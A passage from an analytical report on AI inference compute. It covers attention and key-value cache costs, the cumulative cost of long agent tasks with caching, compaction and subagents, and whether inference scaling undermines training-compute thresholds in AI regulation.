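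Llama does only about 16 FLOP of attention for each byte it reads from the cache. An A100 can do roughly 150 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so reading the cache takes about ten times as long as the arithmetic. For a prompt that nearly fills the window and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the attention arithmetic for the answer would take one A100 about 3.5 seconds at its rated speed, while reading the cache would take 34 seconds. (In practice, the work would be divided among many chips.) A FLOP count doesn't include the time spent reading the cache. Prefill avoids most of this time because the chip can use each key and value for many tokens at once.

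The cache also raises the cost of a request by taking up memory, which limits how many requests a server can process together. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. If the provider stores Llama's parameters at one byte each, 235 gigabytes remain, enough for the caches of 56 requests with 8,000 tokens each but only three with 131,072. The cost of reading the parameters is then split among three requests instead of 56.

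The cache matters much less at moderate lengths. *RAP* (2026), a paper on shrinking the cache, reports measurements of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model serving one request at a time on an A100. With 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, the cache-dependent part of a decode step took 0.8 to 2 milliseconds, out of 24 to 70 for the whole step. Shrinking the cache made the model slower at 4,000 tokens and only 11% faster at 32,000. In a commercial service, the cache would probably start to matter at shorter lengths, because requests served together share the parameter reads but not the cache reads.

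The time to read the cache for each new token grows in proportion to the context length, but the total amount of data read from the cache over a whole answer can grow faster. Doubling the length of a long answer to a short question doubles the number of decode steps and roughly doubles the average cache size, so the total amount read increases about fourfold.

### Designs that flatten the growth

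Developers have several ways to reduce the arithmetic or memory that long contexts require. Some reduce both, and many models combine several of them.

| Design | Effect on the quadratic term | Effect on the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key-value heads | None | Divides its size by the number of query heads per key-value head |
| Sliding window of w tokens in every layer | Replaces it with a linear term, 4Ldwn | Stops it growing after w tokens |
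| Full attention in one layer in four | Divides it by four | Divides its growth by about four |
| Sparse attention to k selected tokens | Replaces most of it with a linear term, 4Ldkn, but leaves a smaller quadratic term | Cuts reading but not necessarily size |
| Merging every m tokens into one cache entry | Divides it by m | Divides its size by m |

Llama 3.1 405B uses the first design. Its 128 query heads share eight key-value heads, so the cache is a sixteenth of the size it would be if each query head had its own. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, because every query head still compares every pair of tokens. FlashAttention also keeps the quadratic term because, as Raschka explains, it reduces memory traffic but still calculates full attention exactly. A provider that says it has made attention efficient may therefore have changed only its memory use.

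A layer with a sliding window compares each token only with a fixed number of the most recent tokens. With a window of 2,048 tokens, it makes about one thirty-second of the comparisons that full attention would make on a text of 131,072 tokens, and about one in 244 on a text of a million tokens. The layer has no direct access to anything older than the window, so developers often add some layers with full attention, which bring back part of the quadratic term. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use sliding windows, as Epoch AI notes in a later comparison of how models scale.

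In a hybrid with linear attention, most layers replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates after each token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one version, Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer looks up what the summary already holds under that token's key and adds only the difference from the new value, while older information gradually fades. The work per token is the same at any context length. But a fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail of a long text, so developers usually keep some layers with full attention.

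Two large open models use this design. Hugging Face's model card *Kimi K3*, for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lists 69 layers with Kimi Delta Attention and 24 with full attention, so the model's quadratic term is about a quarter of what it would be if all 93 layers used full attention. Qwen3.5 has 45 layers with linear attention and 15 with full attention, which reduces the term by a factor of exactly four and raises the crossover from about 35,000 tokens to 138,000.

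A hybrid model uses less compute on long requests than a full-attention model, but its compute grows almost as steeply with context length. For a million tokens, Qwen3.5 needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, compared with 10¹⁸ if every layer used full attention, but the growth exponent at that length falls only from 1.97 to 1.88. The hybrid design divides the quadratic term by four, so that term overtakes the linear term at a context length four times as long. Beyond that length, compute still approaches quadratic growth.

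The effect on decode can be larger. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test with a million tokens of context in which Kimi Linear, a smaller forerunner of Kimi K3, took 1.84 milliseconds per output token, while a model with full attention took 11.48. At 4,000 tokens, the two models ran at nearly the same speed. Having fewer full-attention layers would not by itself explain the sixfold gain. Smaller caches probably also helped by letting the chips serve more requests together.

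Some experimental hybrids use no full attention. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) tests models with one sliding-window layer for every five linear ones. Their memory use stays constant once the text exceeds the window, and their compute grows in proportion to length. According to the paper, linear attention becomes faster than full attention at about 8,000 tokens, so short requests gain little from it.

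**Sparse attention.** A layer with sparse attention first runs a search over the earlier tokens that takes little compute, then applies ordinary attention only to the highest-scoring ones. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot adopted sparse attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. The 24 layers that had full attention in K3 now select at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, which is about one position in 490 at the end of a million-token text. Every earlier token remains available for the next selection, so the model can still attend to the beginning of the text.

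The search is still quadratic, because the model must score all the earlier tokens to find the best ones. Each score takes much less compute than a full comparison, so the crossover comes at a much longer context, but the exact figure depends on the design of the search as well as on N, L and d. A provider that reports only the 2,048 selected positions would leave out the part of the compute that grows fastest.

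**Compressed caches.** A model can also store less for each token, or store one entry for several tokens. Kimi K3 stores less per token in its full-attention layers by compressing the keys and values. SGLang, a project that develops software for running models, puts this cache at about 27 kilobytes per token on each chip. The cache is far smaller than Llama's, but it still grows with every token, and a full window of about a million tokens would take roughly 28 gigabytes per chip.

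DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model series that merges cache entries. Some layers combine each small group of tokens into one entry, then use sparse attention to choose among the entries. Others combine much larger groups and compare each token with all the entries. Both types also keep a sliding window of recent tokens in full detail. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 27% as much FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache, although it has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash uses 10% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 7% of its cache. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the savings compared with full attention would be greater. DeepSeek estimates that the new cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads.

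DeepSeek converts its FLOP counts into equivalent operations on 8-bit numbers, because its models do some of their arithmetic, including the search, with 4-bit numbers. The conversion makes sense for estimating cost, since chips can often process shorter numbers faster. But SB 53 counts every integer or floating-point operation equally, so DeepSeek's figures can't be copied directly into a legal declaration.

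Attention designs are still changing quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a 40-layer model in which two layers use sliding windows and the other 38 use a new version of compressed sparse attention. A law that specified a single attention formula would soon be wrong for some of the models it covered.

### When cost is superlinear

The total compute for a request to a model with full attention always grows superlinearly, meaning faster than in proportion to length, but the effect is small until the length is a substantial fraction of the crossover. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 2.2 at a tenth of the crossover, which is close enough to two for most purposes, and by three at the crossover. Compute also grows superlinearly in hybrids and in models with sparse attention or merged cache entries, though their crossovers come at longer lengths. In a model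 that uses only sliding windows or linear attention, compute does not grow superlinearly once the text is longer than the window.

The compute needed to produce one more token is 2N + 4Ldn, which rises less than proportionally with context length because the 2N term is fixed. In a full-attention model, the size of the cache and the time needed to read it for each token are both proportional to context length. All three grow at most linearly, whereas the compute for the whole request grows superlinearly.

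A high growth exponent also doesn't mean that a model uses a lot of compute. At 131,072 tokens, a length that both models accept, Qwen3.5 has an exponent of 1.49 and Llama 3.1 405B has one of 1.40. Yet Qwen needs about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for the request and Llama needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁷, twenty times as much. Qwen's compute grows more steeply mainly because it uses so few parameters per token that attention accounts for a larger share of a much smaller total. A rule that flagged models for superlinear growth would therefore flag Qwen before Llama. Total compute is the better measure of scale, and the exponent is useful mainly for predicting how that total will change as people use longer contexts.

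These calculations need design details that Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek publish but most leading American companies do not. Outsiders can get some indication from response times. In Epoch AI's tests, these grew faster than linearly with prompt length for several OpenAI models and almost linearly for two Anthropic models. The providers know N, L and d, so they can do the calculation exactly.

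## Adding up the cost of a long agent task

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a test, receives the result, and then outputs the next action. Each pass through the loop, called a step, is a separate request to the model. Nothing is stored in the model between requests, so the agent's software sends the whole history again every time. The cost of a task is the sum of the costs of these requests, and it can grow with the square of the number of steps even if the cost per token is the same at any context length.

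### Two hundred steps

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps and each one adds 5,000 tokens to the history, which ends at one million. The first request contains 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000 and the last a million. Together they contain

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 5,000 × 20,100 = 100.5 million tokens.

Without caching, the model would process all 100.5 million tokens from scratch, although only a million of them are distinct. With full attention, each of these uncached requests also adds a compute term that grows with the square of its context length, and the sum of those terms grows with the cube of the number of steps.

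Prompt caching avoids most of this work. The provider keeps the key-value cache from one request to the next, so each step needs prefill only for its 5,000 new tokens, and prefill for the whole task falls to one million tokens. But each step still uses the stored history. The second step reads 5,000 cached tokens and the last reads 995,000, which adds up to

5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 5,000 × 19,900 = 99.5 million cached tokens.

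The provider bills for all of these, at a reduced rate.

The agent's software can also shorten the history by having the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. If the software does this every 50 steps, when the history reaches 250,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49), or about 6.1 million, cached tokens in each stretch. Over the four stretches it reads 24.5 million, roughly a quarter of the earlier total. Writing the summaries and carrying them forward adds a few per cent.

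Compaction also makes the total grow in proportion to the number of steps, because each step reads about 125,000 cached tokens on average however long the task continues. Every agent has to do something like this eventually because context windows are finite. With a window of a million tokens, the quadratic growth in this example can't last beyond step 200.

The total depends on the number of steps as well as the final length of the history. An agent that reached a million tokens in 100 steps of 10,000 would read 49.5 million cached tokens, half as many. The software company exe.dev, which makes a coding agent, points out in *expensively quadratic* that the cost is the number of tokens times the number of calls. It therefore thinks an agent's tools shouldn't refuse to return large outputs, because the agent will read the whole file anyway, and reading it in five pieces means paying for the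 history five times.

### Why the bill is a poor guide to compute

In Epoch AI's example for Claude Opus 5, a request with 100,000 cached tokens, 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents, including 5 cents for reading the cached tokens. With 900,000 cached tokens, the request costs 48 cents, including 45 cents for the cached reads. That is almost six times as much for the same amount of new text.

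Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens for ordinary input to Opus 5, $6.25 for input that it also writes to the cache, and $0.50 for cached reads. The table applies these rates to the 200-step task, excluding output charges and the small cost of the summaries. Anthropic doesn't publish Opus 5's design, so the last column instead shows the compute for a model with the design of Llama 3.1 405B and a million-token window.

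| Method | Tokens prefilled | Cached tokens read | Input price, Opus 5 | Compute, Llama design (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 100.5 million | 0 | $502.50 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Caching | 1 million | 99.5 million | $56.00 | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Caching, with compaction at 250,000 tokens | 1 million | 24.5 million | $18.50 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Caching cuts the price by a factor of nine and the compute by a factor of about 73. A cached token doesn't go through the model's parameters again, so it only adds the compute for attention between it and the new tokens. That compute depends on the model's design. Between Epoch AI's two requests, the compute for the new tokens would rise fivefold in a model like Llama but would not rise in one that used only linear attention.

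Much of the cost of a cached read comes from the time chips spend rereading the cache for every output token. The charge for cached reads doesn't reflect that time, because it counts each cached token once per request, whether the model writes ten tokens or a thousand.

Providers also set prices for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached reads at a tenth of the input price on most models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. The 99.5 million reads therefore cost about $50 on Opus 5 and about $20 on either Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, even though new input costs twice as much on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5. Customers pay half price for work that can wait and double for faster output from Fable 5.2.

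If the provider used caching, multiplying all 100.5 million tokens by two FLOP per active parameter would overstate the compute due to the parameters a hundredfold. The estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP per task for System B would likewise be too high if its model read most of its 100 million tokens from a cache. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic warns that the one it introduced with Opus 4.7 may produce up to 35% more tokens for the same text.

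### What agents use in practice

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest public record of everyday agent use. It covers 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers worked with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median step, the model read about 119,000 cached tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. At list prices, cached reads made up 59.5% of spending and output made up 11.2%.

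The median session cost $0.61, but the mean was $9.70 and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. A later, larger release, described in SyFI TraceLab's *What does a coding session / request / step cost*, gives similar figures, with a median of $0.79, a mean of $11.80 and a 99th percentile of $209.

Heavy users spend far more. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, followed one developer at a Taiwanese electronics company who used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days. The developer's agent made 31,901 requests, averaging about 480,000 input tokens each. Cached reads accounted for $7,601 of the $8,785 bill, which would have been $77,059 without caching. The developer used 15.3 billion tokens, far more than the average Meta employee. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each, according to figures in Epoch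 AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

The worked example has about 100 cached reads for every token prefilled. The ratio was 139 for Peng and colleagues' developer and 22 in TraceLab. The agent that built and ran the experiments in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of ways to connect agents to tools, used 1.6 billion cached reads, at a ratio of 33. The example is therefore on the high side but within the measured range.

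The ratios are lower partly because caches expire. *TokTier* (2026), which reanalyses the TraceLab data, finds that 96% of a step's input came from the cache if less than a minute had passed since the previous step, but only 17% after more than an hour. Zhu and colleagues estimate that because of cache misses, the agents prefilled about 3.8 times as many tokens as the new material required. They also infer that Claude and GPT-5.5 mostly process their own output a second time, as input to the next step. Assuming that each token is prefilled once therefore gives a lower limit on compute, and a provider that did so would underestimate its own.

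Compaction also varies between products. By default, Codex compacts before the history reaches 272,000 tokens, while Claude Code lets it grow to a million. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions. Epoch AI suggests that keeping a long history could make sense if a model's serving cost grows only linearly with context. That may be true for the provider, but the customer still pays for reading the history at every step. At a million tokens, each further step on Opus 5 costs 50 cents in cached reads, whereas starting again with 50,000 tokens of essential material costs 31 cents once. exe.dev argues that restarting a conversation is very likely cheaper than continuing it. However, the new context may leave out something the agent needs.

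### Longer and harder tasks

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in a single turn. They attribute the gap to "exponential growth" in input, though resending a steadily growing history at each step makes the total input grow quadratically.

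Their results also show that a task's token use is hard to predict, so a provider that wants to know it will have to meter it. The largest of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Difficulty ratings by human experts helped only a little. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly and consistently guessed too low.

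In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examines how cost changes with task length, using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task an agent can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to do it. Ord estimates that GPT-5 costs about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per human hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much.

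Resending the history can't easily explain all of that. If the number of steps rose in proportion to task length, quadratic growth would multiply the cost by about seven. The rest is probably because the agent was near the limit of its ability, where extra spending leads to little progress. Ord cautions that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. But if they are all too high by the same factor, the ratio of 25 still holds.

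In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Both arguments can be right, because Ord compares tasks of different lengths at one time, while Epoch AI follows a fixed level of performance over time. Spending per task can keep rising if people use the savings to attempt longer tasks.

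Researchers have begun to test agents with very large budgets. METR (2026) proposes measuring agents' performance as a function of total spending, and finding the budget at which humans become better value. In its trial, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each could spend up to $10,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is about a thousand times the mean cost of a TraceLab session.

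### Many short contexts instead of one long one

An agent can also give parts of a task to subagents, each with its own context. Suppose ten subagents each take 20 of the 200 steps. Each reaches 100,000 tokens and reads 5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 950,000 cached tokens. Together they read 9.5 million, about a tenth of what the single agent read. On Opus 5, the input price falls from $56 to $11. With Llama's design, the compute falls from 4.9 × 10¹⁸ to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, because splitting the task shrinks the quadratic term tenfold but leaves the work done with the parameters unchanged.

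Subagents need instructions, which reduces the saving. Giving each one a 20,000-token briefing would add about four million reads, and the main agent would also have to read their reports. Splitting the task would still require far fewer reads than using one long context.

Estimates of hardware capacity support this. Epoch AI calculates that the world's latest Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second if every request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, but only 500 million if the input were 128,000 tokens. The chips would process 160 billion input tokens a second in the short requests, 2.5 times the 64 billion in the long ones, while also producing 16 times as much output per input token. These figures are for a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 that processes all its input afresh.

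Splitting a task among subagents works best when the parts are independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example where they aren't, debugging a complex system, in which each fix reveals problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. A subagent without that history might have to rediscover it.

Short contexts are cheap, so an agent can use many more of them. A thousand subagents like the ones above would process 100 million distinct tokens, as many as System B. Their input would cost about $1,100 on Opus 5, and no request would exceed 100,000 tokens.

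### Why the task must be the unit

A limit on the size of a request would therefore miss most of an agent's usage. The largest request in the 200-step example contains only 1% of the tokens the agent sends. In TraceLab, the 99th-percentile cost was $0.72 for a single step and $178 for a session. A developer could also use compaction or subagents to keep each request within a limit of, say, 250,000 tokens, and still run the agent for any length of time.

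The measure has to cover the whole task, including failed attempts, summaries and the work of every subagent. METR's definition of a task is a useful start. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand tasks, and a measure of compute should do the same. But METR doesn't count work as a long task if people could easily divide it among parallel workers, such as a search through ten million words. When measuring compute, a search for one answer should count as one task even if a thousand subagents share it, because the user receives their combined result.

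Existing logs don't always show where a task begins and ends. The median session in TraceLab contained one user instruction, but the average was nine, and some sessions stayed open for days. If a provider counted each session as one task, it would combine unrelated jobs. Counting each instruction separately would split a long job whenever the user typed "continue".

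## Testing whether a training threshold misses capable systems

Critics of training thresholds argue that a developer can train a modest model, run it with far more inference compute than usual, and end up with a system as capable as the ones the law targets. Ansari makes a strong version of this claim. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that relies on repeated sampling or longer reasoning. Those figures illustrate the argument and are not measurements. The claim has four parts:

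1. Extra inference makes a given model more capable.
2. The gain is large enough to replace a substantial amount of training.
3. Some systems below the threshold reach the level of capability that concerns regulators.
4. The threshold therefore misses them.

### Ord's argument

Ord made the argument twice in 2025. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the earlier and bolder version, gives a rule of thumb for a model's effective training compute, which is the training compute it would need to perform equally well without extra inference. Each tenfold increase in inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference, the exponent rises to 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so Ord rounds its effective training compute to 10²⁷ FLOP. By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the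 European threshold can perform like one trained with well over California's.

The 0.7 comes from the middle of a range in earlier research, which suggested that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. The model in the example could therefore perform like one trained with anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

Ord expects the problem to appear first on a small number of important tasks. A developer that could not afford 100,000 times the usual inference for all its customers might afford it for a few jobs.

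In the first version, Ord warned that inference "threatens to break" the use of training thresholds. In the October version, he says only that it complicates them and that regulators need not abandon them. Extra inference often stops helping beyond some point, and pushing that point further takes substantial research. Large models also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

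Ord responds to the worry about plateaus by noting that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, and o3 probably had much more training. The comparison shows that OpenAI found ways to use that much inference, not that a small model would keep improving over the whole range.

### Hooker's wider doubt

Sara Hooker doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk, for several reasons besides inference. According to Erben and colleagues' summary of the 2024 paper, Hooker objected that small models often outperform larger ones, that neither the 10²⁵ nor the 10²⁶ threshold has a clear scientific basis, and that the rules did not explain how to count compute for newer designs. Hooker also argued that thresholds ignore data quality and better training techniques.

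Erben and colleagues accept much of this. Their main reply is that a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than track a fixed level of capability. Regulators can adjust the threshold as training methods improve, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be unusually capable. They also propose standard methods for counting compute and a cross-check against hardware use.

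These replies work fairly well for improvements in training but less well for inference. Better training methods eventually spread to most developers, so a regulator can respond by moving the threshold. But a model has the same training compute whether it answers in a second or works for a week. To cover Ord's 10²⁴ model, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to that level, which would also cover every model of that size that nobody runs with extra inference. Even Erben and colleagues, who would keep inference after release out of the threshold, accept that a combined figure could be useful in some contexts.

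### Evidence that inference raises capability

The cleanest evidence comes from the board game Go. Ord reports that the final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves before playing. Without the search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a strong professional. The network's parameters were identical in both cases, so the whole 2,130-point difference came from inference.

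With o1, its first reasoning language model, OpenAI published a chart of the model's scores on a mathematics competition. Ord reads the chart as showing that 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI warns against drawing precise conclusions because the chart has few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis.

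Repeated sampling can also keep improving results as the number of attempts grows. Brown (2025), in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute*, found that the share of problems a model solves at least once often rises steadily with each tenfold increase in attempts, over four orders of magnitude. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one is correct. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a user with a thousand business plans would mostly have to read them to judge which is best.

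### How much training it replaces

Ord's rule is based partly on estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They studied five techniques, including repeated sampling, search in board games and step-by-step reasoning, and gave different rates for different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference (orders of magnitude) | Training saved (orders of magnitude) |
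|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very concrete skills | 1–2 | About 1 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

They had seen the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics, and expected few economically important tasks to be like this. Some dangerous tasks might be, however. For example, an attempt to break into a test system either works or fails, so a program can check thousands of attempts, but checking a design for a biological weapon would take laboratory work.

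The rates apply only over a limited range. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of techniques to save at most 2 to 3 orders of magnitude, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other. In the board game Hex, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took about 1.6 orders of magnitude more search when play was weak, but the trade-off disappeared as play approached perfection. Epoch AI likewise says the range over which training and inference can replace each other is often a few orders of magnitude.

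On these estimates, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one at the European threshold on most language tasks by using 10 to 100 times as much inference. Ord's jump to 10²⁷ would need a task whose answers are easy to check or an unusually good combination of techniques. The estimates also predate reasoning models, which developers train to make good use of long outputs.

### Ruiloba Portilla's comparison

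*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is a more recent test that covers reasoning models. It examines whether inference could defeat the thresholds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes for an international agreement. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Both thresholds are much lower than the ones in force.

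Ruiloba Portilla took scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models on standard tests, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main comparison uses four tests:

- GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions;
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition;
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields;
- AA-LCR, which asks about long documents.

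Results were grouped by number of tokens into eight bands and, separately, by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP. Each point on the curves is the average of the ten best scores in a band.

Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. In every half-year of releases, scores levelled off, and sometimes fell, at high enough token counts. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens and usually reached their best scores at larger budgets. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

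The plateau is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curves join results from different models. A weak model that reasons at great length falls in the highest token band, so the levelling off partly reflects which models use the most tokens. Testing one model with a steadily increasing token budget might give a different result.

#### The trade-off figure

Ruiloba Portilla estimates the trade-off from the number of tokens that models need to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The 1.4 in the post's appendix comes from the same token counts, so the appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 1 to 2 orders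 of magnitude.

The token counts are totals for the whole test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the smaller models used at most about 8,100 tokens per question on average and the larger ones about 560. At 8,000 tokens, the quadratic term is only about 4% of the compute for a model with Llama 3.1 405B's design. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about contexts long enough for that term to account for most of the compute.

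Token counts also don't reflect differences in compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson give a rule of thumb that the compute for one inference is close to the square root of training compute. If that holds here, the model with ten times the training compute uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller model would use 14.4 times as many tokens but about 4.5 times as much compute. The rule can fail badly for mixture-of-experts models, whose training compute can differ widely even when their active parameter counts are similar.

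A more serious problem is that the two groups probably differ in more than training compute. The models that averaged 560 tokens per question probably answer after a little working, while those that averaged 8,100 were probably trained to reason at length. If so, part of the apparent effect of inference comes from better training.

The 70% mark is also well below the current top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, 96.3% by GPT-6 Astra. Scores on such a short test are also noisy. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% depending on the prompt and settings, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 198 questions.

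The trade-off figure supports Ord's example, although Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the results slightly undermine it. If 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one order of magnitude of training compute, one order of inference replaces about 0.7 orders of training, which matches Ord's rule. With the corrected figure of 1.2, the model in Ord's example would gain slightly more. The objection to Ord therefore depends entirely on gains reaching a plateau. If they stop after two orders of magnitude of extra inference, the model performs like one trained with about 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP and never approaches the performance of one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

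#### Two models from one family

The post also compares two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released on the same day, so differences between developers and release dates affect the comparison less. The larger model has 5.1 billion active parameters and the smaller has 3.6 billion, but the larger took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every inference budget.

Which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from a given proportional increase in tokens. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The post describes these as gains per additional token, but the appendix calculates them on a logarithmic scale. Each rate comes from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

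Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but the paper's data suggest the opposite. The larger model tends to gain more from extra reasoning on harder tests, so the smaller one falls further behind as both reason longer. That would make inference least effective as a replacement for training on the hard tasks that regulators care most about, although a comparison of two models can't settle the matter.

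#### Synthetic data and the limits of the study

Ord also worries that a developer could use heavy inference to write excellent training data, train a better model on it, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla can't observe whether companies do this but finds that conditions favour it. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, and smaller models are cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index has been falling about 73-fold a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give estimates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold.

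A training threshold can partly account for this route. The European Commission already counts the inference used to produce private training data, so each repetition of the cycle adds to a developer's total.

Ruiloba Portilla names scarce data as the study's main limitation. There are too few public results to show whether the trade-off is changing, most training figures for closed models are estimates, and the tests lean towards science and mathematics. The study also leaves out repeated sampling, in which a system makes many attempts and keeps the best. System B runs many copies in parallel, so it may work more like repeated sampling than like a single model thinking for longer.

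### DeepSeek-R1 and other models below the threshold

DeepSeek-R1 is the standard example of a capable model below the threshold. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that the model matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. Caparelli Piochi concludes that training compute no longer reliably predicts what a deployed model can do.

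The example shows that a model below the threshold, R1, can match a leading one, o1, at least on published tests. It doesn't show that inference made the difference, because o1 also reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, since OpenAI likely built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If R1 matched o1 with about a tenth of the training compute and a similar amount of reasoning, the main cause must have been more efficient training. The comparison would support the claim about inference only if R1 used far more inference than o1.

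A comparison with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, would be more relevant. But R1 also differs from GPT-4o in its reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues observe that this stage used a small share of R1's training compute but produced disproportionately large improvements. All the compute used in this stage already counts towards the threshold.

Separating the effects of training and inference would take at least four tests, with R1 and the model DeepSeek built it from each producing short and long outputs. If the earlier model improved just as much with long outputs, inference would explain the gain. If not, R1's training would have made the extra inference useful. Epoch AI's account of reinforcement learning suggests that it makes possible some tasks the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference, but largely by teaching the model to use longer outputs productively,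 so a provider needs both the training and the inference.

Better training methods can make a system more capable without it crossing a training compute threshold, even if it uses no more compute at inference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some enhancements made after pre-training match the gains from much more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. Adding inference compute to the measure would still miss enhancements that don't lengthen the output.

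#### Other cases

The two gpt-oss models are also below the European threshold, at about 5 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The family scores 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, which is above the 65% that Artificial Analysis gives for experts with doctorates but well below GPT-6 Astra's score. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP as well, because they are small.

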